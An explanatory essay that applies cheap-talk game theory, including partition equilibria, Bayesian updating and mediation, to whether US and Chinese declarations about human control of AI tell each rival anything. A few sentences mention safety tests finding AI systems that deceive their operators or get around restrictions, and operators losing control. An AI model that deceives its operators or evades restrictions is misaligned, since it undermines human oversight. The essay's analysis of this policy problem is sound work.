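# Shared interests and the informativeness of costless statements between rival states, with AI restraint as the test case

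## What a costless statement between states can and cannot tell

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and leaders of both countries have said that humans must stay in control of it. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House said that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Two months later, after Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, the American Treasury secretary described a similar understanding about military decisions, though VOA found no written statement that included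 it (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

Neither government gave anything up by making these statements, and each has to work out what it has learned about the other. A government that intended to tightly restrict its AI systems would say that humans must stay in control, but a government with no such intention might well say the same.

Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the early 1980s under the name "cheap talk". Their broad answer is that a listener can learn something from a costless statement when the two sides want partly the same thing. The information is only coarse, and it gets coarser as the gap widens between the response the speaker wants and the response the listener would choose if it knew everything.

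### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitments

Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and give the listener no means of checking them. Farrell and Rabin (1996) define it in nearly these terms in *Cheap Talk*, and they warn that "cheap" describes only the sending. The listener's response can still greatly harm or benefit the speaker. Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, a review of research on diplomacy, illustrates the distinction with an example: a signal that costs $100 to send is costly, but a free signal that leads somebody else to take $100 from the sender is still costless.

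A costly signal is an act or statement that a dishonest speaker would lose too much by imitating. Building arms and mobilizing troops are the usual examples in international relations. A possible example for AI is a state letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. Inspections would expose secrets, which would hurt a state that planned to break its word more than a state with nothing to hide. The loss has to be greater for dishonest speakers, because if honest and dishonest speakers can both easily make the gesture, the listener learns nothing from seeing it.

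A binding commitment removes some of the speaker's future options or attaches a penalty to using them, so the listener can rely on the speaker's later conduct without knowing much about its character. Few commitments between states are binding in the way a contract in a domestic court is. Trager reports that scholars often trace the credibility of alliances to the reputation a state would lose by backing out. A leader who breaks a public pledge may also be punished at home (an "audience cost"). These penalties somewhat blur the line between binding commitments and cheap talk, since even a president's remark may expose the speaker to them.

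The three devices are easier to tell apart once we separate the jobs a statement can do. A statement can inform, by changing what the listener believes about something already true of the speaker or the world. It can also coordinate. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Susan and Roberto want to eat together and don't much care where. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they pick the same good restaurant and 0 if they pick different ones. Susan says where she is going and Roberto follows, which solves the problem even though Susan had no secret to reveal. The "communication channel" for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is partly a solution to a coordination problem, since both sides gain from knowing which line to call. Finally, a statement can commit the speaker, by changing what the speaker will later want or be able to do.

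The question of whether a government can learn anything from its rival's declaration about human control would arise even if neither government ever signed a treaty.

### Types, and how a listener updates

In game theory, a speaker's type is what it privately knows or wants. Farrell and Rabin introduce the idea with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer, Rayco, has two jobs to fill and thinks high and low ability are equally likely. In the table, the first number in each cell is Sally's payoff and the second is Rayco's.

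| Sally's type | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low ability | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally can say which type she is. A lie would put her in a job she dislikes, so she has no reason to lie, and Rayco has no reason to doubt her. Now suppose one number changes, and the demanding job pays so well that a low-ability Sally would also get 2 from it. Both types now want Rayco to believe they have high ability, so both will claim it, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. The words are the same and still costless, but Sally's wish to be believed no longer depends on whether they are true. Farrell and Rabin call a message "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

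Real cases mostly fall between these two, and a small calculation shows what partial information looks like. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is cautious about AI and a 50% chance that it is reckless. Suppose also that cautious states declare that humans must stay in control 90% of the time, and reckless ones 60% of the time. The rival makes the declaration. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives

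P(cautious | declaration) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

Suppose 90 of 100 cautious states and 60 of 100 reckless states make the declaration. Cautious states then make 90 of the 150 declarations, so a listener who hears one should raise its belief that the speaker is cautious from 50% to 60%. The declaration is informative, meaning that it gives a rational listener reason to change its beliefs, but there is still a 40% chance that the speaker is reckless.

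If both kinds of state always make the declaration, 100 of the 200 declarations come from cautious states, and belief that a declaring state is cautious stays at 50%. If reckless states make it only 10% of the time, 100 of the 110 declarations come from cautious states, and that belief rises to about 91%. How informative a declaration is depends on how many times more often a cautious state would make it than a reckless one. Solemn wording or a grand setting helps only if it raises that ratio.

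Silence is also evidence, and it is stronger than the weak evidence from a phrase that nearly every state uses. In the first version of the example, 10 cautious states and 40 reckless ones stay silent, so a listener who hears nothing should lower its belief that the state is cautious from 50% to 20%.

Since the declaration is costless, a reckless state's reason for not making it must lie in how the listener would respond. A rival that believes the declaration might propose joint inspections, which the reckless state would then have to dodge. Or the reckless state might prefer to look like a determined racer, in the hope that others give up the race. If every reckless state gains from being thought cautious and has no competing reason to stay silent, the 60% becomes 100% and the example turns into the second version of Sally's.

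MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by an American research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, draws on speeches by Xi and by the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang. Whether these speeches are signals in the technical sense depends on what a Chinese leadership indifferent to those dangers would have said on the same occasions, which we can't learn from the speeches alone.

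### Why talk can always fail

Even when interests match perfectly, the theory doesn't guarantee that talk will be informative. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. The glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007) defines it as an equilibrium in which the speaker's message doesn't depend on its type and the listener's action doesn't depend on the message.

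Suppose that in Sally's first game, Rayco ignores what she says. It then relies on its 50-50 prior, under which the undemanding job is worth 1.5 to it on average and the demanding job 0.5, so it always offers the undemanding one. Since her words change nothing, Sally may as well say anything, and Rayco is therefore right to ignore her. This is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing course alone.

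In some games babbling is the only equilibrium. Two examples from MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk are a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and a game in which the speaker wants the same response whatever its type. According to the notes, preferences are at least partly aligned more often than one might think.

Farrell and Rabin think that babbling in Sally's first game is absurd as a prediction. People who share a language don't treat "my ability is high" as noise. They start from its usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right for a job interview. But Farrell and Rabin also reject the prediction that speakers will reveal as much as their incentives allow. In another example, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she reveals it, Rayco hires her for that task and she gets 2. If she doesn't,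 Rayco does best to hire her as a well-paid manager who will choose the task, and she gets 3. Full disclosure can be an equilibrium, but only if Rayco interprets "I won't tell you" as disclosing one task or the other. A government with unwelcome test results can also decline to comment.

States have more reason to suspect each other than Sally and Rayco do. A leader who plans an attack wants the victim unprepared, and a leader ready to make concessions wants to hide that, since the other side might settle for less. Trager notes that such incentives have led some scholars to conclude that only costly signals influence governments. The models don't support so strong a conclusion, because in them talk can inform under some conditions. Whether it does in a given case also depends on whether the listener expects it to, which has to be determined from evidence.

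### What one AI power cannot see in another

Dividing states into "cautious" and "reckless" hides several different things that a state building advanced AI may know and its rival may not. The state may know what its tests have found, such as how often its systems deceive their operators or get around restrictions. It may also know what it intends to do, such as whether it will let software choose military targets. Its priorities are partly private too, since two governments with the same test results can rank safety, growth and military advantage quite differently. Finally, it may know how much it would give up for caution, perhaps in months of delay. This is the hardest to infer from a declaration, because a state that would accept a year's delay and a state that would accept a week's can both say sincerely that humans must stay in control.

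A head of state may also not know all of this. If a private company ran the tests, he may have at most a summary of them. In the models, the speaker is assumed to know its own type, which is a somewhat too strong assumption for AI.

Such gaps help make the official talks fragile. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes American-Chinese discussion of AI safety as vulnerable to concerns over intent, access and verification, among other things. A listener that can't see the test results or send anyone to look has only the statement and its own estimate of why the speaker made it.

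### Warnings and promises

A warning describes a danger that both sides face, such as one found in test results. A promise states what the speaker intends to do or not do. A restraint statement is a promise by a state to limit how it builds or uses advanced AI.

Official texts often contain both a promise and a warning. The Lima statement combined a promise of human control over nuclear decisions with a rather weak warning, a call to consider the risks of AI carefully. An address that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published contains, in a single passage, calls to take the risks of AI seriously and to keep AI under human control, but it uses "we should" throughout, so it's hard to say who has promised what. A listener can reasonably believe one part of such a text and doubt the other.

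If a state finds that its operators are losing control of its AI systems, and an accident in a rival's laboratories would hurt both countries, it has a good reason to warn the rival, and the rival has a good reason to listen. But a state that found nothing alarming might give the same warning, because a rival that slows down over a false alarm loses ground in the race. A warning therefore passes the self-signaling test only to the extent that the speaker's fear of the rival's accident outweighs its interest in delaying the rival.

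A promise has to pass a further test. Farrell and Rabin call a message "self-committing" if the speaker, once believed, would have an incentive to do what it said. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and each wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both go after the stag get 9 each, and two who both go after rabbits get 7 each. If they split up, the one hunting stag gets 0 and the one hunting rabbits gets 8. A hunter who says "I will hunt stag" and expects her partner to believe it will hunt stag, since 9 is better than 8, so the promise is self-committing. It isn't self-signaling, because a hunter who means to go after rabbits also wants her partner to hunt stag, which gets her 8 instead of 7.

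Here "stag" stands for restraint and "rabbits" for racing ahead. A state that plans to race still gains if its rival holds back, so it will promise restraint as readily as a state that means it. Which of the two games fits better depends on how much each state fears loss of control, meaning AI systems acting outside the control of those who run them. If both fear it enough, each does better under joint restraint than by racing alone, and a promise at least gives its maker a reason to keep it. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that in the stag hunt the promise is still not credible and the talk achieves nothing. Farrell and Rabin see the force of this argument, but they suspect that in practice talking would do a good deal to get the hunters to hunt the stag.

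## One issue: why partly shared interests yield coarse messages

Sally is one of two types, and her interests either match her employer's or clash with them. A government that has tested its AI systems might have found anything from a trivial fault to the beginnings of a disaster, and it might want its rival to react somewhat more strongly than the rival would choose to. Sally's games cannot represent this partial disagreement. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents a model that can, and most later theory of cheap talk starts from it.

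### A speaker who wants slightly too much

Let θ, the speaker's type, be the level of danger the speaker has found, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst case). The listener can't see θ and at first thinks every level equally likely. It then hears a costless message and chooses y, how far to slow its own AI development, on the same scale. Its loss is (y − θ)², so it wants to match its slowdown to the danger, and doubling the error quadruples the loss.

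The speaker's loss is (y − θ − b)², where the bias b is the gap between the response the speaker wants and the one the listener would choose if it knew θ. With b = 0.05, a speaker who has found a danger of 0.40 wants a slowdown of 0.45. The listener knows b and everything else about the game except θ.

Crawford and Sobel's variables are abstract, and the danger and the slowdown only illustrate them. Equal likelihoods and squared losses are a special case, which economists call "uniform-quadratic" and use because the algebra is easy. The general model, as Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) restate it in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, mainly requires that each side have one best response to each level of danger, that these responses rise with the danger, and that the speaker always want a larger response than the listener does.

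### Why full honesty unravels and intervals survive

Suppose the listener takes every report at face value. A speaker who has found 0.40 and wants a slowdown of 0.45 then reports 0.45. The listener knows b, so it can predict this and subtracts 0.05 from whatever it hears. But a speaker who expects the subtraction reports 0.50, and a listener who expects that subtracts 0.10. No discount stops the exaggeration. Changing the wording doesn't help either. If the listener can work out θ exactly from the message, it will choose y = θ, and the speaker then does better by sending the message of a speaker with a slightly higher θ.

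Now suppose the two sides have only three messages, "slight", "serious" and "grave", and the listener responds to them with slowdowns of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A speaker that has found a danger of 0.10 wants a slowdown of 0.15. "Slight" produces a slowdown that is 0.08 too small, and "serious" produces one that is 0.15 too large. The speaker would like to exaggerate a little, but "serious" would exaggerate too much, so it truthfully says "slight".

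Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the speaker divides the possible levels of danger into intervals (a partition) and reveals only which interval contains the true level. The messages are coarse but not vague, because both sides know the exact boundaries of each interval. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

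### How wide the intervals are

The boundaries follow from two conditions. First, a listener who knows only that θ lies in some interval minimizes its expected loss by choosing the midpoint. Second, a speaker whose θ falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages for the intervals below and above it. If it strictly preferred the upper message, speakers just below the boundary would also prefer that message and send it.

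Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1, where N is the number of messages. A speaker at the boundary tᵢ wants a slowdown of tᵢ + b. It is indifferent when the midpoints of the two neighbouring intervals are equally far from that wish:

(tᵢ + b) − (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 = (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 − (tᵢ + b)

Rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

So each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The upper message has to deter a speaker who already leans upwards, and it can do that only by covering an interval so long that the response overshoots what the speaker wants.

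If the first interval has length L, the N intervals together have length NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Hence L = 1/N − 2b(N − 1), and the boundaries are

tᵢ = i/N + 2bi(i − N)

The first interval must have a positive length, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, where b is the bias. Two messages require a bias below 1/4, three require one below 1/12, and four require one below 1/24.

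With b = 0.05, three messages are allowed (2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6) but four are not (2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2). The boundaries are 0.13 and 0.47, and the midpoints are the slowdowns of 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73 from the example above. The listener's expected loss is about 0.016. Without any message, it would choose 0.5 and expect a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The three messages therefore remove about four fifths of the expected loss from not knowing θ.

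| Bias b | Most messages possible | Intervals | Listener's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0 to 0.20; 0.20 to 1 | 0.043 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | shortest 0 to 0.02; longest 0.74 to 1 | 0.003 |

Once b reaches 0.25, the first of the two intervals has zero length and the only equilibrium is babbling. The two sides' interests are still far from opposed at that point. A speaker that has found a danger of 0.2 would want a slowdown of 0.45, and both sides would want more slowdown for a greater danger.

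The speaker's incentive to exaggerate also hurts the speaker. It can't mislead the listener on average, since the listener's average slowdown is 0.5 whatever the two sides do. In the three-message equilibrium with b = 0.05, the speaker's expected loss is about 0.018. If the speaker could bind itself to report θ exactly, the listener would choose y = θ and the speaker's loss would be b², or 0.0025. Before it learns θ, a biased speaker would therefore prefer to give up the ability to exaggerate, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

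### Which equilibrium to expect

An equilibrium can have fewer messages than the limit on N allows. With b = 0.05 there is also a two-message equilibrium, with its boundary at 0.4, and a babbling equilibrium. Applied work usually assumes the equilibrium with the most messages, because both sides expect to do better in it. Chen and colleagues don't find this argument compelling, because the speaker already knows θ when it talks, and speakers with different θ disagree about which equilibrium is best. For example, a speaker with θ = 0.45 prefers babbling because it produces exactly the slowdown that speaker wants, 0.5.

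Their alternative is a condition they call "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium meets it if the speaker with the lowest type does at least as well as it would by proving its type. When b = 0.05, that speaker, who has found no danger at all, wants a slowdown of 0.05. If it proved its type, it would get a slowdown of 0, which misses by 0.05. With three messages it gets 0.07, which is closer. With two it gets 0.20, and under babbling 0.50, so in both cases it would rather prove its type. Only the three-message equilibrium meets the condition, and Chen and colleagues show that in the uniform-quadratic case the equilibrium with the most messages is always the only one that does.

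They derive the condition from small, realistic changes to the model, so it is less arbitrary than it might look. In one version, a few speakers always tell the truth and a few listeners always believe what they hear. In another, lying carries a slight penalty. As these changes shrink to nothing, the equilibria (within a class in which higher types send higher messages) approach ones that satisfy the condition. This is a fairly good reason to predict the finest partition when the speaker and listener already talk to each other, but a weaker one when two governments have no settled sense of what each other's phrases mean.

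An older test, due to Joseph Farrell, asks whether a speaker could upset an equilibrium with a new phrase whose meaning is plain. When the uniform-quadratic case has more than one equilibrium, none passes. Suppose the speaker adds a fourth word, "catastrophic", to the three-message equilibrium, and the listener at first responds to it with a slowdown of 0.95. Every speaker with a θ above about 0.79 would prefer this to the 0.73 that "grave" gets. The listener would then lower its response to 0.90, and would also respond less to "grave", which would now cover only the less severe of its former cases. Speakers with lower θ would then have a reason to use the next stronger word. With b = 0.05, no four-interval equilibrium exists, so the new word can upset the old equilibrium without leading to a finer one.

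### When the conflict is small

Spector (2000), in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences*, showed that the most informative equilibrium approaches full disclosure as the two sides' preferences converge. But it does so slowly. Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, worked out how precisely the speaker communicates each state when the bias is small. In the uniform-quadratic case with a constant upward bias b, his formula implies that the interval around a danger of θ has a length of roughly √(8bθ). Because of the square root, cutting the bias to a quarter only halves the interval. With a bias of one thousandth of the scale (b = 0.001), the exact solution has 22 messages, and the most alarming message still covers almost 9% of the scale.

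Dilmé's formula also covers listeners who don't think every level of danger equally likely. A listener that thinks severe danger rare responds below the midpoint of each interval. This widens the gap between its response and what the speaker wants, so the higher intervals have to be longer still. Suppose the listener thinks a danger near 0 three times as likely as one near 1, with the likelihood falling steadily in between. For a small bias, the top interval is then about a quarter longer than if the listener thought all levels equally likely. If the listener instead thinks high levels more likely than low ones, its expectations offset the effect of the bias, which would otherwise make the higher intervals longer, and the speaker communicates different levels about equally precisely. A sceptical listener is thus harder to warn both because it starts from a lower estimate and because the warning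 it gets is coarser.

A closer match of interests doesn't always make messages more informative, because coarseness builds up from one level of danger to the next and can also shrink. Suppose a speaker wants its rival to overreact to small dangers and underreact to large ones. The intervals covered by its messages lengthen over the low part of the scale, where the bias is upward, and shorten over the high part, where it is downward. If the speaker loses its downward bias about large dangers, the intervals there stop shortening, and its messages about large dangers become coarser even though the two sides now agree more. In Dilmé's example, replacing a central banker with someone equally hawkish on high inflation but more lenient on low inflation can leave everybody worse informed. Communication does improve when the bias shrinks uniformly.

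These results assume that the sides disagree about the best response. In an earlier paper, *Skewed Information Transmission*, Dilmé (2018) modeled two sides that agree exactly on the best response and differ only in how they weigh mistakes. The listener minds a slowdown that is too large as much as one that is too small. The speaker minds the first mistake only half as much as the second. If the speaker observes the danger perfectly, full honesty is an equilibrium. But with the slightest bias, or the slightest noise in what the speaker observes, every equilibrium is significantly coarse. In the partition equilibria of the noiseless game, each interval is twice as long as the one below it, so the top one covers more than half the scale however many messages the sides use.

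This seems close to how two AI powers might differ. Both might say that a known danger of 0.6 calls for a slowdown of 0.6, while one mainly fears an accident and the other mainly fears falling behind unnecessarily. And no government observes the danger of its AI systems without noise. The result depends on a kink in the payoffs, meaning that even a tiny error in one direction must cause a proportionately larger loss than the same error in the other. With the smooth losses of the standard model, tiny errors in either direction cause almost no loss, and Spector's conclusion holds. It's hard to say which assumption describes a government better, so a small gap between stated aims is weaker evidence that talk will be precise than Spector's theorem suggests.

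### Shared fear measured against rivalry

So far b has been just a number. To connect it with fear and rivalry, take the following illustration, which is not from the literature. Suppose the speaker's payoff is

−k(y − θ)² + ry

The first term is the shared stake. An accident in the rival's laboratories would hurt the speaker too, so it loses when the rival's slowdown doesn't fit the danger, and k measures how much. The second term is rivalry: the speaker gains r for each unit by which the rival slows, whatever the danger. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives −2k(y − θ) + r = 0, so the speaker's preferred slowdown is y = θ + r/2k. Completing the square shows that the payoff is the same as −k(y − θ − r/2k)² apart from terms the speaker can't influence. This is the uniform-quadratic model with

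b = r/2k

When r = 0.6 and k = 1, the bias b is 0.3, and nothing the speaker says about the danger informs the listener. With k = 2 the bias is 0.15, which allows two messages, one for dangers below 0.2 and one for dangers above it. With k = 6 the bias is 0.05, which allows the three messages worked out earlier. The speaker can convey some information only if b is below 1/4, which means that k must be more than twice r.

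Greater fear of an accident therefore makes talks more informative only if it grows faster than rivalry. If a new generation of AI systems doubles both what each state stands to lose from an accident and what each stands to gain from the other's delay, b does not change and the talks convey no more than before. A leader who sincerely says that AI frightens him more than it did last year has told his rival about k, but the rival also needs to know how r has changed. Measuring k or r for the United States and China is a separate problem.

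Neither number has to be fixed. In *Cheap Talk with Endogenous Conflict of Interest*, Antić and Persico study a speaker and a listener who each choose a parameter before they talk, such as a shareholding in a common enterprise. These choices determine how far their interests conflict. Two governments could do something similar by strengthening or cutting the ties through which an accident on one side would hurt the other.

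The model also implies that the most alarming messages are the least precise. In the three-message equilibrium, the lowest message covers 13% of the scale and the highest covers 53%. The highest also accounts for nearly four fifths of the listener's remaining expected loss. A speaker that has found a danger of 0.95 sends the same message as one that has found 0.50, and both get a slowdown of 0.73. When the danger is 0.95, both sides would have preferred a slowdown of 0.95 to one of 0.73. But the listener can't tell the two cases apart, because a state that had found 0.50 would also have used any stronger word available.

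Which messages are coarse depends on the sign of b. If a state has had an accident of its own and wants its rival to react less strongly than the rival would choose, the pattern reverses. Reassurances become coarse and admissions of serious danger become precise, because a state that wants calm has little reason to overstate the problem. A listener should therefore first ask whether the speaker wants a stronger or weaker reaction than the listener would choose.

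Even for a speaker with an upward bias, the pattern isn't universal. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker already knows θ, at no cost. In Pei's (2015) *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, the speaker must first gather information at a cost, and an upward-biased speaker can then be more precise when it recommends larger actions. Serious safety testing is expensive, and a government chooses how much of it to do. So the claim about alarming messages is fairly safe for a government that already has its results, but less so for one still deciding what to look for.

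A more important weakness of the illustration is that the term −k(y − θ)² makes the speaker worse off when the rival slows too much as well as too little, and a racing state might not mind its rival slowing too much. Suppose it fears only under-reaction, so that it loses k(y − θ)² when y is below θ and nothing when y is above. Its payoff then rises with the rival's slowdown at every level of danger. It therefore always wants the maximum slowdown, however large k is, and its warnings convey no information.

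Warnings from a frightened state are informative only if that state would also lose something by frightening its rival too much. It might expect to benefit from the rival's AI research in medicine, or worry that a panicking government would do something rash. These reasons are plausible but rather weaker than the fear of an accident. Whether talk between AI powers is informative still depends on them, and a leader's statements about how dangerous AI is don't reveal them.

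### When every type wants the same response

Promises of restraint run into this problem more often than warnings do. Suppose θ now measures how cautious the speaker is, and the listener slows down more the more cautious it believes the speaker to be. If cautious and reckless states both want the listener to slow down as much as possible, the bias varies with θ instead of being a small constant. It is greatest for the most reckless state, to which an informed listener would hardly respond. As Chen and colleagues note, the only outcome is then uninformative, for the same reason as in the second version of Sally's game.

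Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, studied the general case of a speaker who wants the same thing whatever the facts are, and whose listener knows what that is. Their examples are salespeople who want to sell the product with the higher commission and lawyers who want a favourable ruling. Lipnowski and Ravid found that talk can still inform the listener in some of these games, provided every message the speaker sends gives it the same payoff.

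In their main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first, and 0 if he passes neither. He passes a reform if he is more than 75% sure it is the good one, and is indifferent at exactly 75%. If he believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend the second reform.

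But suppose it recommends the second reform whenever that one is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. The lawmaker is then exactly 75% sure that a recommended second reform is good, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75. This leaves him indifferent, and he passes it half the time, which is worth 1 to the think tank on average. The think tank recommends the first reform only when it is good, so he always passes it, which is also worth 1. The think tank now has no reason to prefer either message, and the arrangement is an equilibrium. It has gained credibility by making the self-serving message less informative, and it gets 1 instead of the 0 it would have got without any communication.

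The think tank manages this because it has a second-best outcome to recommend. A state that wants its rival to hold back may have none. In a game about restraint with Lipnowski and Ravid's numbers, the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker is cautious, and it will pause its AI development only if it is at least 75% sure. The speaker wants the pause whatever its type. Some messages can raise the rival's confidence only if others lower it below 50%. The rival would continue development after hearing those others, so the speaker would never send them. Their theorem implies that the speaker in such a game does no better by talking than by staying silent.

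Now suppose the same speaker commits in advance to always declare restraint if it is cautious, and to declare it one time in three if it is reckless. A declaration would then make the rival exactly 75% sure that the speaker is cautious, which is just enough for the rival to pause, and the speaker could expect a pause two times out of three. The declaration would use the same words as before, but the speaker could no longer make it every time. Lipnowski and Ravid show that in nearly all games with finitely many states and actions, a speaker with transparent motives either gets its best possible outcome from talk alone or would strictly gain from being able to commit itself.

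## Repeated talks, intermediaries and unknown motives

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker sends one message, which arrives intact. The speaker can lie without penalty, and the listener knows the speaker's bias. Talks between governments rarely meet all of these conditions. Relaxing them usually lets the speaker convey more, though the gain is smaller than one might hope when the bias is small. As before, θ is the danger the speaker has found and b is its bias.

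### A second round before the decision

In 2004 the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed that two sides can usually do better by talking twice before the listener acts than with one message. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) describes Krishna and Morgan's construction, which works as follows when b = 0.05.

In the first round, the speaker says whether the danger is above 0.4. At the same moment, each side names a number from 1 to 8. They add the two numbers and divide by 8. For five of the eight possible remainders, the speaker will say nothing more about a danger above 0.4. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other can't change the odds.

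If the danger is below 0.4, the speaker then says whether it is above 0.1, and the listener slows by 0.25 if it is and 0.05 if it is not. If the danger is above 0.4, the lottery determines whether the speaker says more. Five times in eight, the listener hears nothing further and slows by 0.7. Three times in eight, the speaker also says whether the danger is above 0.6, and the listener slows by 0.8 if it is and 0.5 if it is not.

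A speaker that has found a danger of exactly 0.4 wants a slowdown of 0.45. If it says "below", it gets a slowdown of 0.25 and a loss of 0.04. If it says "above", it gets either 0.5, which is nearly right, or 0.7, which is much too high, and its expected loss is again 0.04. A speaker that has found a slightly lower danger honestly says "below", because saying "above" risks overshooting.

The extra rounds reduce the listener's expected loss only from 0.0159 to 0.0158, and the reduction is at most about 8% for biases up to 1/8. Extra rounds matter more when the conflict is larger. For biases between 1/4 and about 0.35, a single message conveys no information, but another of Krishna and Morgan's equilibria still conveys some. Goltsman and colleagues knew of no informative direct talk at larger biases. Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart's more general theory of long conversations covers only games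 with a finite number of possible states, so it doesn't settle the question for a continuous scale of danger.

A standing dialogue therefore doesn't become much more informative just because the delegates meet often. In these models, the second round helps because the speaker has to make its first claim without knowing whether it will get to refine it, and neither side controls whether it will. Governments don't decide at random whether to keep talking, and a government that can walk out whenever it likes controls the odds of another round. There may be better arguments for standing dialogues, such as the reputation a delegation builds over years, but these models contain only one fact and one decision, so they can't be used to assess that.

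### Messages that go astray

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found in *Noisy talk* that an unreliable channel can carry more information than a reliable one. If b = 0.1 and the channel is perfect, the speaker can say only whether the danger is above 0.3, and the listener's expected loss is 0.0308.

Now suppose one message in 126 gets lost. A speaker stays silent about a danger below 0.04, says "serious" if it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and says "grave" if it is above 0.32. A listener that hears nothing can't tell whether there is little danger or a warning was lost, so it slows by 0.10 instead of the 0.02 that real calm would justify. This is much closer to what a speaker with a low θ wants, so that speaker has less reason to exaggerate, and three messages become possible instead of two. The finer messages alone would cut the listener's loss by 0.0028, but the lost messages add back about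 0.002, leaving the loss at 0.0300.

Blume and colleagues show that a little noise helps at almost every bias below 1/2. The exceptions are isolated values such as 1/8 and 1/18, where the best one-message equilibrium can't be improved on. Between 1/4 and 1/2, any amount of noise beats a perfect channel, because a perfect channel conveys nothing. When the two sides' interests match exactly, noise only does harm.

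A speaker's possible ignorance can also keep talk informative. Blume and colleagues cite a model by David Austen-Smith in which the speaker may not have learned anything, and the listener can't tell whether it has. Silence can then come from a speaker with nothing to report or from one with a mild result, and talk remains informative at levels of bias where it otherwise wouldn't. A government that may or may not have tested its AI systems is in roughly this position.

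### An intermediary that blurs

A mediator, in Goltsman and colleagues' model, is a neutral party that hears the speaker's report in private and recommends a slowdown, which the listener is free to reject. They proved that for biases up to 1/2 the listener's expected loss under the best possible mediation is

b(1 − b)/3

Neither direct talk, over any number of rounds, nor a noisy channel can do better than the best mediator, since a mediator could imitate either. Two rounds of direct talk can do as well as the best mediator when b is at most 1/8, but no finite number of rounds can when b is between 1/8 and 1/2. When b is above 1/2, a mediator can't help at all.

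Goltsman and colleagues also solved the case of arbitration, in which the listener must obey the arbitrator's recommendation. The best arbitrator gives the speaker the slowdown it asks for, up to a cap of 1 − b, which leaves the listener with an expected loss of b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias b | One direct message | Best mediation | Best arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.15 | 0.0433 | 0.0425 | 0.0180 |
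| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0747 |

At b = 0.05 the mediator is nearly useless. At b = 0.3 it reduces the loss by 16%, from 0.0833 to 0.0700, while a single direct message would not reduce it at all. The direct message fails because even a speaker that has found no danger wants a slowdown of 0.3. Admitting to a danger near zero would get it almost no slowdown, while the alternative message would get it about 0.5, which is closer to 0.3.

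The mediator fixes this by raising the low recommendation. When the speaker reports a danger below 0.13, the mediator always recommends a slowdown of 0.30. When the report is higher, it recommends 0.57 about 87% of the time and 0.30 otherwise. A listener told "0.30" knows there is a 47% chance that the danger is above 0.13, and 0.30 is its best response. A speaker with a mild finding is now willing to report it.

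A mediator that only passed reports on, or only left things out, would add nothing, because the speaker could do that itself. To be useful here, it has to randomize and keep the original report secret, and both sides have to trust it to do so. A scientific panel seems unlikely to agree to understate a danger one time in seven, and a panel that publishes everything governments tell it is only passing reports on. The case for panels therefore has to rest on something else, most obviously their ability to run their own tests. These models don't cover that, because they assume that only the speaker has any information.

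The models also assume that one side has information and the other acts, whereas Washington and Beijing each have test results and each decide how fast to develop AI. Goltsman and colleagues note that when both parties have private information, even a mediator that only withholds information may be valuable, because deciding what to withhold may require both sides' reports. So the formula isn't an upper limit on what an intermediary could do for two AI powers.

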